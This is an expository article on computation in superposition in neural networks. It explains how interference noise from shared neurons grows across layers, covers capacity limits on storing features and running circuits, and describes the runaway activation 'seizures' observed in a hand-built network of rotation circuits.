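# Runaway activation cascades in neural networks whose features share neurons

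## Features that share neurons and the noise they make

A runaway activation cascade is a failure in which noise inside a neural network switches on neurons that should be silent. Their signals add noise to the rest of the network, which switches on more neurons that should be silent. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq observed this in a small network whose weights they had set by hand, and called it a "seizure". By the last layer, the network's average result was no better than a guess.

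A network can hold many more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, but each feature then adds a little noise to the others. The amount of noise and what limits it depend on a few basic properties of neurons.

### Neurons, thresholds and margins

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. In most of the work on cascades, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. A layer's outputs, called its activations, are the inputs to the next layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and every later layer reads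 from that total. Noise that one layer adds to the stream therefore reaches every later layer unless something removes it.

A negative bias gives a ReLU neuron a threshold, so it outputs 0 until its weighted input exceeds the magnitude of the bias. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) uses such a neuron to compute a logical AND. The neuron's output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 1 if some property is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

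The neuron tolerates different amounts of noise in the two silent cases. With both inputs off, the total is −1, so stray input of up to 1 doesn't activate the neuron. With one input on, the total is exactly 0, so any positive noise activates it. A neuron's margin is the distance between its noise-free total and its threshold, and in the second case it is zero. Changing the bias from −1 to −1.5 would raise that margin to 0.5, but it would also reduce the neuron's output from 1 to 0.5 when both inputs are on.

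### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The activations of a layer with d neurons are a list of d numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Much of the research on how networks work internally assumes that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A later neuron reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that some quantities in language models instead vary along curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions. Nearly every calculation about interference still assumes one direction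 per feature.

If all the feature directions are at right angles, every read-out is exact, but only d such directions fit in d dimensions. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Storing more features than dimensions this way is called superposition. Each read-out then contains the feature's own value plus interference noise, which is the sum of small contributions from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

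Superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features in a single dimension. One feature pushes the activation up by 1 and the other pushes it down by 1. Two ReLUs, one reading the positive side and one the negative, recover both features unless they occur together, when they cancel and neither is detected. If each feature is present independently on 5% of inputs, they occur together on 0.25%. The expected squared error over the two features is then 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a network that keeps one feature and always treats the other as absent. Sharing stops being better once each feature is present half the time. It also depends on the ReLUs, because the best linear read-out captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

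Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training finds arrangements of this kind. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, using the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b holds the biases. When the features were always present, the networks kept one feature per dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks packed in more, first as opposite pairs and later in other regular shapes. Five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU did not pack in extra features.

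The ReLU in these models removes negative interference with no drawback. If a feature should be 0 but interference makes it −0.3, the ReLU outputs 0. A negative bias can also push small positive interference below zero, so that the ReLU removes it too, but the same bias shrinks the features that are actually present. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to full-sized networks.

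In a more recent toy example, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 separate ReLUs, one for each input feature. When trained to minimise the squared error, as is usual, the network computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Active features therefore leaked through shared neurons into the outputs of absent features, and the network reduced this leak by making all its outputs too small. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81 for those outputs, where an exact answer would have a slope of 1.

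### How much noise, and how often it crosses a threshold

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and stores each feature along a random direction of length 1. The dot product of two such directions is zero on average, and its square averages 1/d, because a direction's d squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average. If k features are active, each at strength 1, and we read out an absent feature, the result should be 0, but it is the sum of k small overlaps with random signs. Their variances add up to k/d, so the sum's typical size is √(k/d). Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same estimate in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. They also prove that, when the directions' coordinates are independent Gaussian draws, the read-outs of absent features follow a bell curve whose spread is almost exactly √(k/d) in a wide layer.

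Suppose d = 1,000 and the threshold is 0.5, halfway between the 0 that an absent feature should give and the 1 that a present one should. The margin is then 0.5. Suppose also that there are 10,000 absent features, each with a neuron meant to detect it.

| Active features (k) | Typical noise | Chance that it exceeds 0.5 | Expected false activations among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00000029 | 0.003 |
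| 20 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.013 | 127 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.057 | 570 |

With ten active features, a false activation occurs about once in 350 inputs. With a hundred, about 570 neurons are wrongly on at the same time, several times as many as are rightly on. The noise only roughly triples, but that narrows the margin from five standard deviations to about 1.6. Because the tail of a bell curve thins out so fast, the chance of crossing the threshold rises about 200,000-fold. Most of the false activations are weak, exceeding the threshold by about 0.14 on average, whereas a neuron detecting a real feature would output 0.5. Noise also silences five or six of the hundred features that should register.

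The number of stored features does not appear in √(k/d) at all. It matters only because each absent feature is one more chance for an accident: twice as many absent features give twice as many false activations, while going from ten active features to twenty gives about 700 times as many. This is why sparsity does so much of the work. Extra width helps only slowly by comparison. To bring the noise back to 0.1 with a hundred features active, the layer would need 10,000 dimensions, and at that size nearly every feature in the example could have a dimension to itself. (Li and colleagues derive exact minimum widths for layers that must get a whole family of such decisions right.)

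The directions in real networks are not random, so the estimate needs checking against trained ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured 40 published matrices of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into features. For each matrix, they computed the lowest average squared interference that any linear read-out could achieve and compared it with the theoretical minimum for a matrix of that shape. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum. All 40 trained matrices did worse, by 0.55% to 20%.

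The random model therefore slightly underestimates the noise. In the worst of those cases, the typical noise would be about 10% larger, which would make a false activation roughly nine times as likely with ten active features. Real features also do not switch on independently of one another. Features that seldom occur together can share a dimension with almost no interference, and Shi and colleagues describe models in which features that often occur together help to reconstruct each other. The table is a better guide to how steeply false activations rise than to their exact number.

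### Storing features and computing with them

In that example, a false activation only makes the read-out wrong. When the read-out is a step in a longer computation, the error can affect later steps.

Computation in superposition means performing more computations than there are neurons, with only a few of those computations in use on any one input. Computing ANDs is a simple case. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, so giving each pair its own AND neuron would take 4,950 neurons. Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons than pairs when the number of features is large. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates whenever two or more features in its subset are present. The network tests whether two particular features are both present by averaging the neurons that take input from both. Some of these neurons may be active when the two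 features are not both present, because other features in their subsets are active. As long as few features are active at once, these false activations are rare enough for the averaging to dilute them.

Some authors use the term "computation in superposition" for a single layer, but *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) requires several, because the largest errors first appear in the second layer. The paper considers a large network that contains many small networks, called circuits, only a few of which are needed for any given input. Signal from the active circuits leaks into inactive circuits that share their neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still in place, so they can process the leaked signal and pass it on as if it were genuine. In the next layer, part of it returns to the active circuits as noise. This matters for the study of cascades because a network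 with one computational layer doesn't have these errors, so training doesn't push it to suppress them.

This limits what we can learn about cascades from the toy networks, including the 2022 networks that formed pentagons and the 50-neuron network with 100 ReLUs. In a small experiment by Linsefors, one-layer networks trained on clean inputs spread each circuit across many neurons. When Linsefors added noise to the inputs, to imitate the output of an earlier layer, each trained circuit used only a few neurons, which leaves fewer paths for noise. Linsefors describes the work as unfinished, but the change is in the direction expected from the argument.

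The difference also shows in a network's capacity. *Circuits in Superposition 2* finds that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square of the width, so a layer twice as wide can run about four times as many circuits. Shi and colleagues report a similar limit, which Adler and Shavit (2024) reached by a different argument. They counted the bits needed to specify which of many possible sets of ANDs a network should compute, and found that at fixed depth and precision the number of outputs can grow no faster than slightly below the square of the width. Their bound applies to a design flexible enough for every task in the family, and a single specialised task may need less. The two independent arguments give roughly the same limit, and both contradict a belief that Linsefors and Bushnaq say they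 often meet, that superposition lets a network carry out exponentially many independent computations because it can store exponentially many features.

The flat part of the ReLU keeps the leaked signal from circulating. As long as the noise reaching a silent neuron stays within its margin, the neuron outputs exactly zero and passes nothing to the next layer, however many inactive circuits run through it. Any noise beyond the margin enters the next layer's input and can then reach neurons that had been well within their own margins.

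## How errors spread while the thresholds hold

To predict when noise will exceed a neuron's margin, we need to know how large the noise is while it is still within every neuron's margin. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate this for their network of many small circuits. They find that noise in the inactive circuits stays roughly constant from layer to layer, while noise in the active circuits grows with the square root of the depth.

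The calculation corrects a design that Bushnaq and Jake Mendel published in 2024. In that design, each layer computed the output of every circuit, active or inactive, and added all the outputs to the residual stream. Bushnaq and Mendel calculated the noise from one layer and argued that it would stay small in later layers. But inactive circuits share neurons with active ones, so their outputs are seldom exactly zero. Each layer therefore added a little noise for every inactive circuit, and the next layer passed that noise through all the circuits' weights again. Linsefors got the same noise for one layer but found that it grew too fast in later layers. Bushnaq suggested a different way of placing the circuits, and Linsefors and Bushnaq published the new calculation in June 2025.

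### Placing small circuits in a large network

Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer runs T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and z of the circuits are active on any input. (D is now the width of the network, which was d in the noise formula √(k/d).) Together the circuits have Td neurons per layer, which is more than D, so they have to share the network's neurons. The examples below use D = 1,000, d = 4 and T = 557, the sizes of a network in *Rotations in Superposition*, which makes Td 2,228.

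Linsefors and Bushnaq divide each layer of the large network into d groups. Every circuit's first neuron goes into the first group, its second neuron into the second group, and so on. This keeps neurons of the same circuit, which are often active together, from sharing network neurons. Within a group, the construction copies each circuit neuron onto S network neurons, and later layers read its value by averaging the copies. In the example, a group has 250 neurons and S is 6, so each network neuron holds copies from about 13 circuits.

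Any two circuits share at most one neuron per group. To guarantee this, the construction spaces each circuit's copies evenly and chooses the spacings by their prime factors, so that circuits with different spacings can overlap only once. This scheme can place at most 557 circuits with six copies each in groups of 250. Counting the available pairs of neurons gives an upper limit of 2,075 for any scheme, but an arrangement that reaches this limit may not exist. The construction reshuffles the circuits' positions at every layer. Without the reshuffling, two circuits that shared a neuron in one layer would share one in every layer, and the errors would be much larger.

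The large network's weight matrix is a sum of T pieces, one for each circuit:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T

Here Uₜ averages the copies of circuit t's neurons, wₜ is the circuit's own d × d weight matrix, and Eₜ copies the results onto the circuit's neurons in the next layer. W is the same for every input, so it includes the weights of all T circuits even when most of them are inactive.

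The calculation also assumes that all the neurons of an inactive circuit output zero, even after a little noise, and that the weights of different circuits are unrelated. The second assumption matters because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activations that leak into other circuits all have the same sign. Unrelated weights turn them into positive and negative contributions, which partly cancel. If the circuits had similar weights, the contributions would add up. The circuits in *Rotations in Superposition* did have similar weights, so Linsefors and Bushnaq embedded the average weights separately and added small negative connections to cancel the systematic part.

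### Three sources of error

A circuit's error at a given layer is the value the large network holds for it minus the value the circuit would have computed alone. Linsefors and Bushnaq divide this error into three parts.

The embedding overlap error is correct signal from active circuits that lands on neurons belonging to other circuits. To estimate it, note that each network neuron holds copies from TSd/D circuits. A circuit has S copies of each neuron, so it shares a neuron with about TS²d/D other circuits, which is a fraction S²d/D of them all. Each of those circuits picks up 1/S of its signal, because the shared neuron is one of the S that the circuit averages. Over all circuits, the average squared leak is therefore

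(S²d/D) × (1/S²) = d/D.

With z active circuits, the squared leaks add up to zd/D, so the typical error in an inactive circuit is √(zd/D). An active circuit receives leaks from only z − 1 others. In the example, one active circuit leaks a sixth of its signal into each of about 74 circuits and nothing into the other 480 or so, which gives a typical error of 0.06 when the signal is 1.

The number of copies cancels out of this average, since more copies make each leak weaker but spread it over more circuits. More copies do reduce the worst-case error. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with every active circuit receives an error of z/S, which is half the signal when three circuits are active and S is 6.

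The propagation error is the previous layer's error after the weights have processed it. It is the largest of the three, and it depends on the route the noise takes through the network.

The ReLU activation error appears when interference changes whether a neuron is on or off. Suppose a neuron's total input should be 0.2, but interference of −0.5 brings it to −0.3. The neuron then outputs 0 instead of 0.2. This error of 0.2 is smaller than the interference, and it can never be larger, because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq already count the full interference in the other two parts of the error, so they can ignore this one.

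### From active circuits to inactive ones and back

Layer 1 has no earlier error to propagate. The designer can choose how the input enters the network, and Linsefors and Bushnaq choose it so that each circuit's first multiplication is exact. A trained network can learn to do the same. The only error at this layer comes from circuits sharing neurons. If a single circuit is active, it has no error, but the inactive circuits that share its neurons pick up some of its signal.

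At layer 2, this leaked signal returns. Each inactive circuit applies its weights to the noise it holds and sends the result to its own neurons. Some of those neurons also belong to an active circuit and are therefore on, so the noise joins the active circuit's signal. Nearly all of the T circuits are inactive, each with a squared error of about zd/D, and on average a fraction d/D of that reaches any particular active circuit. The total is

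T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D².

In the example with one active circuit, that circuit's error jumps from 0 at layer 1 to 0.09 at layer 2. This error is √(Td/D) times as large as the leak that caused it, because so many inactive circuits return a share. It does not appear in toy models with one computational layer.

From layer 3 onwards, each active circuit keeps the error it already had and receives a new contribution from the inactive circuits. The contributions are unrelated, so their squares add. At layer l, the typical error of an active circuit is about

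√((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

In the example, that is 0.13 at layer 3 and 0.19 at layer 5.

Inactive circuits do not accumulate error in this way, because a neuron that only inactive circuits use stays silent while the noise is within its margin. Noise can therefore pass from one inactive circuit to another only through a neuron that some active circuit is using. In the example, one active circuit uses 24 of the 1,000 neurons. The others discard the noise they receive, and at the next layer the inactive circuits start again with a leak of about 0.06.

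If the neurons had no flat part, every circuit would receive noise from all the others at every layer, and the error would multiply by about √(Td/D) each time. Td is larger than D in any network that needs to share neurons, so this factor is above 1 and the error grows exponentially. In the example, the factor is about 1.5, which makes the error more than seven times as large after five layers. With the thresholds in place and one circuit active, only 2.4% of the neurons can pass noise between inactive circuits. By the same reasoning, the factor for this noise falls to about 0.2, so the noise shrinks with each layer.

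The slow growth in active circuits depends on each circuit not amplifying its own error. Linsefors and Bushnaq first stated this condition in *Rotations in Superposition*, where they say that the earlier calculation had also needed it. A neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 1), for example, correctly returns 1 for an input of 1, but it turns 1.01 into 1.02, and the next such neuron turns that into 1.04. In a deep enough circuit of these neurons, even a tiny error would overwhelm the signal. A rotation meets the condition because it leaves the length of an error unchanged.

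They also restored a term they had left out because it becomes unimportant in very wide networks. When z circuits are active, each receives new overlap error from the others at every layer, which adds about l(z − 1)d/D to its squared error by layer l. In the example, with three active circuits, this term reaches 0.04 by layer 5, compared with 0.11 from the returning noise.

These estimates assume that the circuits' weights leave a signal's size roughly unchanged. For the rotation circuits, whose weights have a large common part, the full formula gives much larger errors when several are active. A rotation circuit's correct output is an arrow of length 1, and always guessing the average would give an error of 1. At layer 5, the formula gives a typical error of 0.17 with one active circuit, 0.69 with two and 0.96 with three, so with three the output would be little better than guessing the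 average even if every threshold held. Linsefors and Bushnaq guessed one part of this formula instead of deriving it, and their numerical check of that part found deviations of up to 50% for larger errors.

### How many circuits fit

For the average error to stay well below the signal, zTd²/D² has to be well below 1. The network should also work on its unluckiest inputs. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of n errors is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. There are fewer than Tᶻ ways to choose which z circuits are active, so ln n is roughly z ln T. This puts another factor of z ln T next to the average squared error. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the largest number of circuits is about

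D²/(z²d²).

With one active circuit, this means that the circuits together cannot have more weights than the large network, since each circuit has d² weights per layer and the network has D². In practice, the number of circuits is much lower. In the example, D²/d² is 62,500, but 557 circuits already produce substantial errors. The typical error at layer 2 is 0.09, while the largest error across the 557 choices of active circuit would be about 0.34, rising to 0.67 at layer 5. With ten times as many circuits, the largest error would exceed the signal at layer 2.

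Formulas of this kind describe how capacity grows in very wide networks, and the parts they leave out can be large. Shi and colleagues give the example of Hänni and colleagues' AND construction, whose width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that power is already about 25 billion.

The calculation also averages over many random placements of the circuits, but an actual network has only one, so a particular combination of active circuits produces the same interference every time. If the network often needs a combination with high interference, the errors will be worse than the average suggests. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that when few circuits are active, the errors on different inputs have little in common, so treating them as separate random draws is a fair approximation. That seems reasonable for unrelated circuits but less convincing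 for circuits that a network regularly uses together.

*Ping Pong Computation in Superposition* describes how a network can hold D²/d² circuits with no noise if only one is active at a time. The design divides each layer into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns every circuit its own ordered pair of blocks. The signal passes back and forth between the two blocks, and at each step a large negative bias silences all the others. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, the network can hold 62,500 circuits, over a hundred times as many as in the example. It needs two extra layers and 258 extra neurons per layer, and the input has to specify which pair to use. The author tested an earlier version with 16,384 circuits of width 8, though only for one layer.

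For one active circuit, the number of weights sets the limit, and noise lowers that limit only in designs that allow noise. The ping-pong design silences everything except one block, so it doesn't extend directly to several active circuits. Its author is sceptical of any design with noise in the intermediate layers, on the grounds that the formulas for such a design are hard to turn into concrete numbers.

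*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives an upper limit for logical operations and a design that comes close to it. For inputs with two active features, the design computes m′ ANDs exactly with about √m′ log m′ neurons, and further copies of the network can use its outputs without errors building up. For v active features, the design needs more resources by a factor that grows as v2ᵛ. Borobia and colleagues attribute the design's near-quadratic capacity to applying a threshold after each stage. They contrast it with the multi-layer design of Hänni and colleagues, which works with approximate values between error-correction layers and reaches a capacity of only about the 1.5th power of the width.

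Storage capacity grows much faster because an inactive feature adds no noise, while an inactive circuit passes on whatever leaks into it. *Some Costs of Superposition* estimates the noise from storage alone, and Linsefors and Bushnaq use that estimate to derive a limit of about e^(D/(8zd))/d on the number of circuits whose activations a layer could store.

| Network width (D) | Circuits it can store | Circuits it can run |
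|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,400 | 6,900 |
| 2,000 | 280 million | 28,000 |

The table applies the two formulas to circuits of width 4, with three circuits active, and leaves out the logarithms and constants in the limit on running them. The two limits are close together at a network width of 1,000, but differ by a factor of 10,000 at a width of 2,000. The storage figures are probably too low. Readers of *Some Costs of Superposition* pointed out that the paper treats a worst-case bound on the overlap between two features as the typical overlap. For 100 features in 100 neurons, its formula allows fewer than three to be active at once, although all 100 could be active if each had its own neuron. The author accepted the criticism but expected the qualitative conclusions to hold.

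In their analysis of computing every pairwise AND, Li and colleagues count only the width of the layer that stores the features. For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, which can make a single layer appear to escape the limit on computation. But every AND has its own output neuron and no later layer uses the outputs, so there are no inactive circuits to send noise back.

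### The assumption about silent neurons

The growth formulas and the capacity estimate for noisy circuits assume that noise never switches on a neuron used only by inactive circuits. If noise does switch one on, the direct error is usually small, but the neuron lets noise pass between inactive circuits. As more such neurons switch on, the factor for that route rises from about 0.2 towards 1.5, and noise in the inactive circuits begins to accumulate.

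The calculation doesn't give the size of the margin. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that inactive circuits tolerate "small" noise but don't specify how. They also note that these circuits need a negative bias, which the formulas in *Circuits in Superposition 2* leave out. The formulas can therefore estimate the amount of noise, but judging whether it is too much requires a separate assumption about the margin.

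In the example, a network neuron holds copies from about 13 circuits and receives processed noise from all of them. Averaging over six copies makes a circuit's overall error smaller, but it doesn't reduce the noise in each neuron. If each circuit contributes noise of 0.06, the total is about 0.23 with one active circuit and 0.40 with three. If the margin is 0.5, half the size of a signal, and the noise follows a bell curve, then about 15 of the 976 neurons that should be silent would be on with one active circuit, and about 100 of 928 with three. By this rough estimate, a network of this size could break the assumption even though the average error in its circuits looks small.

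A pair of neurons can remove small errors even while both are on, because the combination ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat above 1 as well as below 0. Linsefors and Bushnaq mention this because about 20% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 are active at a time, many more than in their construction. Low activity is therefore a feature of their particular design, and a trained network without it could still be computing in superposition.

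They expect each circuit to use a small share of the neurons, because any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that theoretical designs generally use sparse weights for a similar reason, to keep irrelevant inputs from interfering. But it reports dense circuits in a toy model that computes pairwise ANDs. This result may be compatible with their expectation, since computing pairwise ANDs takes only one layer.

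When Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the formulas on a hand-built network, neurons that should have been silent switched on. Linsefors later gave the working range of the updated formulas as T(d/D)² below 0.004. For a network of width D = 1,000 and circuits of width d = 4, that sets a limit of T = 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. At a network width of 10,000, the limit would be 25,000 circuits, ten times the number that would fit without sharing.

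## The hand-built network in which the thresholds failed

Linsefors and Bushnaq set every weight of the test network themselves, so they knew what each neuron was for. They could tell when a neuron was on but should have been off, and they could compare each circuit's output with the exact answer. They published the results in *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025, according to *Comp-In-Sup*, a LessWrong index of posts on the subject). The formulas were accurate while the errors were small, but in the later layers the errors grew much faster than predicted.

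### A rotation with a switch

Each circuit in the network rotates a two-dimensional arrow of length 1 by a fixed angle, once per layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq chose rotations only because they wanted something simple. They first tried plain rotations, then realised that these break the assumption in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that inactive circuits still output zero when they receive a little noise. A rotation doesn't change an arrow's length, so an inactive circuit would pass on everything that leaked into it.

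Each circuit therefore has a switch called the on-indicator, a number α that should be 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. The circuit rotates its arrow only when α is 1, and it copies α to the next layer.

The circuit has four neurons per layer. If α is the indicator from the previous layer and (x′, y′) is the arrow after rotation, the four neurons output

ReLU(2α − 0.5), ReLU(2α − 1.5), ReLU(x′ + 2α − 1) and ReLU(y′ + 2α − 1).

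The new indicator is the first output minus the second. Subtracting the new indicator from the third and fourth outputs gives the new arrow. Suppose an active circuit has the arrow (1, 0) and rotates it by 90 degrees, so that (x′, y′) is (0, 1). The neurons output 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The new indicator is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the new arrow is (1 − 1, 2 − 1) = (0, 1), which matches (x′, y′). In an inactive circuit, α, x′ and y′ are all 0, all four totals are negative, and the circuit outputs nothing.

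The two indicator neurons together form a step function that turns an indicator α into 0 if it is below 0.25, 1 if it is above 0.75, and 2α − 0.5 in between. The next layer therefore removes any error of up to 0.25 in either direction. Errors in the arrow aren't corrected this way while the circuit is active, because every angle is a valid value and a slightly wrong arrow can't be distinguished from a correct one. These errors stay the same size from layer to layer, and new ones add to them.

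These formulas determine the margins that the earlier calculation left open. In an inactive circuit whose indicator has picked up some noise while its arrow is still zero, the indicator neuron with a bias of −0.5 switches on once the indicator passes 0.25, the two arrow neurons at 0.5, and the other indicator neuron at 0.75. If only the arrow were noisy, no neuron would switch on until one of the arrow's rotated coordinates reached 1. The circuit's weakest point is therefore the indicator neuron with the lowest threshold, called the low-threshold neuron below.

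### How far the rotations got

The main network had the sizes used in the earlier examples (D = 1,000, d = 4, T = 557 and S = 6), and each circuit had its own random angle. The network performed five rotations in a row, with z = 1, 2 or 3 circuits active.

With one active circuit, Linsefors and Bushnaq ran all 557 possible inputs. With two or three, they drew 55,700 random combinations. That is about a third of the possible pairs but only 0.2% of the 28.6 million possible triples, so they probably did not find the worst triple. They say the worst-case figures for two and three circuits were still changing slightly when they stopped.

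These are the numbers of rotations, out of five, that the network performed better than a guess, which has an error of 1:

| Active circuits (z) | On average over the active circuits | For every circuit on every input tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

Some of these failures have nothing to do with thresholds. When two active circuits share a neuron, their signals add up in it. An arrow neuron that should receive x′ + 1 then receives an extra 2 + u′, where u′ is the matching coordinate of the other circuit's rotated arrow. Only one copy in six has this problem, so the average over the copies is off by (2 + u′)/6. Over both coordinates, the error is typically 0.5 and never more than 0.64. This explains the zero in the last row: no circuit fails at the first rotation when only two are active. With three active circuits, one can share a neuron with each of the others.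 The two errors then add up to about 1, which is as bad as guessing, even though every neuron that should be silent is silent.

When only one circuit is active (z = 1), no second signal can interfere with it, and the first rotation is exact. Any later failure must come from noise that has passed through inactive circuits, so z = 1 is the best case for checking the theory.

### The gap between prediction and measurement

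For one active circuit, the formula predicts that the mean squared error in the arrow starts at 0 at layer 1 and rises by about 0.008 per layer, reaching 0.03 at layer 5. At layer 5, the average circuit did no better than a guess, so the measured value was at least about 1, more than 30 times the prediction. The worst circuit failed earlier. If the errors followed a bell curve, the formula would put the largest of 557 errors at roughly 0.5 by layer 3, but at least one circuit's error was already above 1 at that layer.

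The comparison is less informative with three active circuits, because the formula already predicts a mean squared error of 0.70 at layer 4 and 0.91 at layer 5. A modest excess over those values would be enough to pass the cutoff.

The part of the formula that Linsefors and Bushnaq guessed can't explain the gap, because it describes interference between active circuits and vanishes when there is only one. The circuit can't be amplifying its own errors either, because a rotation doesn't change their length. While the thresholds hold, each layer adds the same amount to the squared error, so a plot of squared error against depth should be a straight line. But the measured errors curved upwards, most strongly in the networks with the highest load.

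Linsefors and Bushnaq also measured the fraction of neurons that were on. With the thresholds intact, it should be 2.4% when one circuit is active and about 7% when three are. The fraction rose above these levels as the signal moved through the layers. They took this as the sign of a seizure, a word they credit to someone who goes by Gurkenglas.

They think that seizures start in the on-indicators of inactive circuits, because these departed from the predictions first, at particularly early layers. According to the theory, the indicators of active circuits should have no error, and in the early layers they had none. They became noisy only deeper in the network or at a higher load. This order fits the margins, since an indicator neuron is the first to switch on in an inactive circuit.

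The evidence for this account is still indirect. It consists of the timing, the count of active neurons and the lack of another source for the extra error. A more direct test would be to force the idle neurons to stay at zero and check whether the error grew linearly again.

### The first step of a seizure

An active circuit's indicator is 1 on each of its six copies. If an inactive circuit shares one of those neurons, one of its own six copies also holds a 1. Averaging the six copies gives the inactive circuit an indicator of 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0. The step function would remove this error because it is below 0.25.

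If the inactive circuit shares neurons with two active circuits, its reading is 1/3, above the 0.25 threshold. The step function then outputs 2 × 1/3 − 0.5 = 1/6 instead of 0, so the circuit sends a signal into the next layer even though it is inactive.

The approximation S²d/D gives a chance of 0.144 that two circuits share a neuron, and a more exact count gives 0.133. When two circuits are active, the chance that an inactive circuit shares a neuron with each of them is the square of this, about 2%, so ten or eleven of the 555 inactive indicators should exceed 0.25 after the first layer.

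An estimate based on the average error misses most of the circuits that start the cascade. With two circuits active, the errors of inactive indicators come in steps of 1/6. Most inactive circuits have no error, about 130 have an error of 1/6, and a few have an error of 1/3. The typical error is 0.09, and if the errors followed a bell curve of that width, only about one indicator in 555 would exceed 0.25.

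When three circuits are active, about 27 inactive indicators should read above 0.25. About one of them will neighbour all three active circuits and read 0.5.

Without further noise, an indicator below 0.5 falls to 0 over the next layers, and one above 0.5 rises to 1. An indicator at 1/3 becomes 1/6 at the next layer and 0 at the one after, so a single leak of this size dies out. An indicator at 0.6 becomes 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, so an inactive circuit whose indicator passes 0.5 ends up fully on even if no more noise arrives. An indicator at exactly 0.5 stays there until noise pushes it up or down.

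Once that has happened, it interferes with the rest of the network as much as a circuit that the input was meant to activate. If ten circuits came on in this way while two were properly active, the network would in effect be running twelve. The typical error of an inactive indicator would rise from 0.09 to about 0.21, close to the level at which the average inactive circuit starts to leak. Individual leaks start out weaker than a fully active circuit. A circuit that reads 1/3 puts 1/6 on each of its own six neurons, which adds only 1/36 to the reading of any circuit that shares one of them. A seizure can develop only if many such contributions land on the same neurons.

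Each network neuron adds up the noise from all the circuits it serves, so a seizure can begin even with one active circuit, when no inactive indicator exceeds 1/6 after the first layer. The noise from the 13 or so circuits that share a neuron typically adds up to a little over 0.2. The indicator weights double it to nearly 0.45, and the low-threshold neuron has a margin of 0.5. The small negative connections that Linsefors and Bushnaq added to the network keep this noise centred on zero but do not reduce its spread. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one idle neuron in eight would be over its threshold at layer 2. Of the 250 neurons that hold copies of low-threshold neurons, 244 should be idle, so about 30 would switch on wrongly in a layer where only 24 neurons should be on.

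Most of those 30 would be only weakly active, with outputs around 0.2, compared with 1.5 for a neuron in an active circuit. The arrow neurons have a margin of 1, more than twice the typical noise, so few of them would be affected yet. This fits the observation that the average circuit still works for four rotations, since the false signals take a few layers to build up.

The damage reaches an active circuit when noise lowers its indicator. If the indicator is 0.6 instead of 1, the circuit's arrow neurons receive a constant of 0.2 instead of 1. Any coordinate of the rotated arrow below −0.2 then gets cut off at zero, and the arrow comes out with the wrong length and direction. The indicator can't be wrong by more than 1, because it is an average of step functions whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, but the arrow's error has no such limit.

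### How much load the network can take

Alex Gibson, who later wrote *Ping Pong Computation in Superposition*, concluded in a comment that the bottleneck was knowing reliably which circuits should be active. Gibson asked how many circuits would fit if the designer had to prevent false activations. Linsefors replied that false activations occur only if the errors get large enough, and that a sufficiently large network should be able to avoid them. Linsefors gave a limit of 0.004 on T(d/D)² as a guide.

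The number comes from plots of predicted and measured errors and not from a derivation, but there is a reason for it to involve this particular combination. A network neuron serves TSd/D circuits, and each of them contributes a squared error of about zd/D. Multiplying the two gives the squared noise that arrives at a single neuron:

S × z × T(d/D)².

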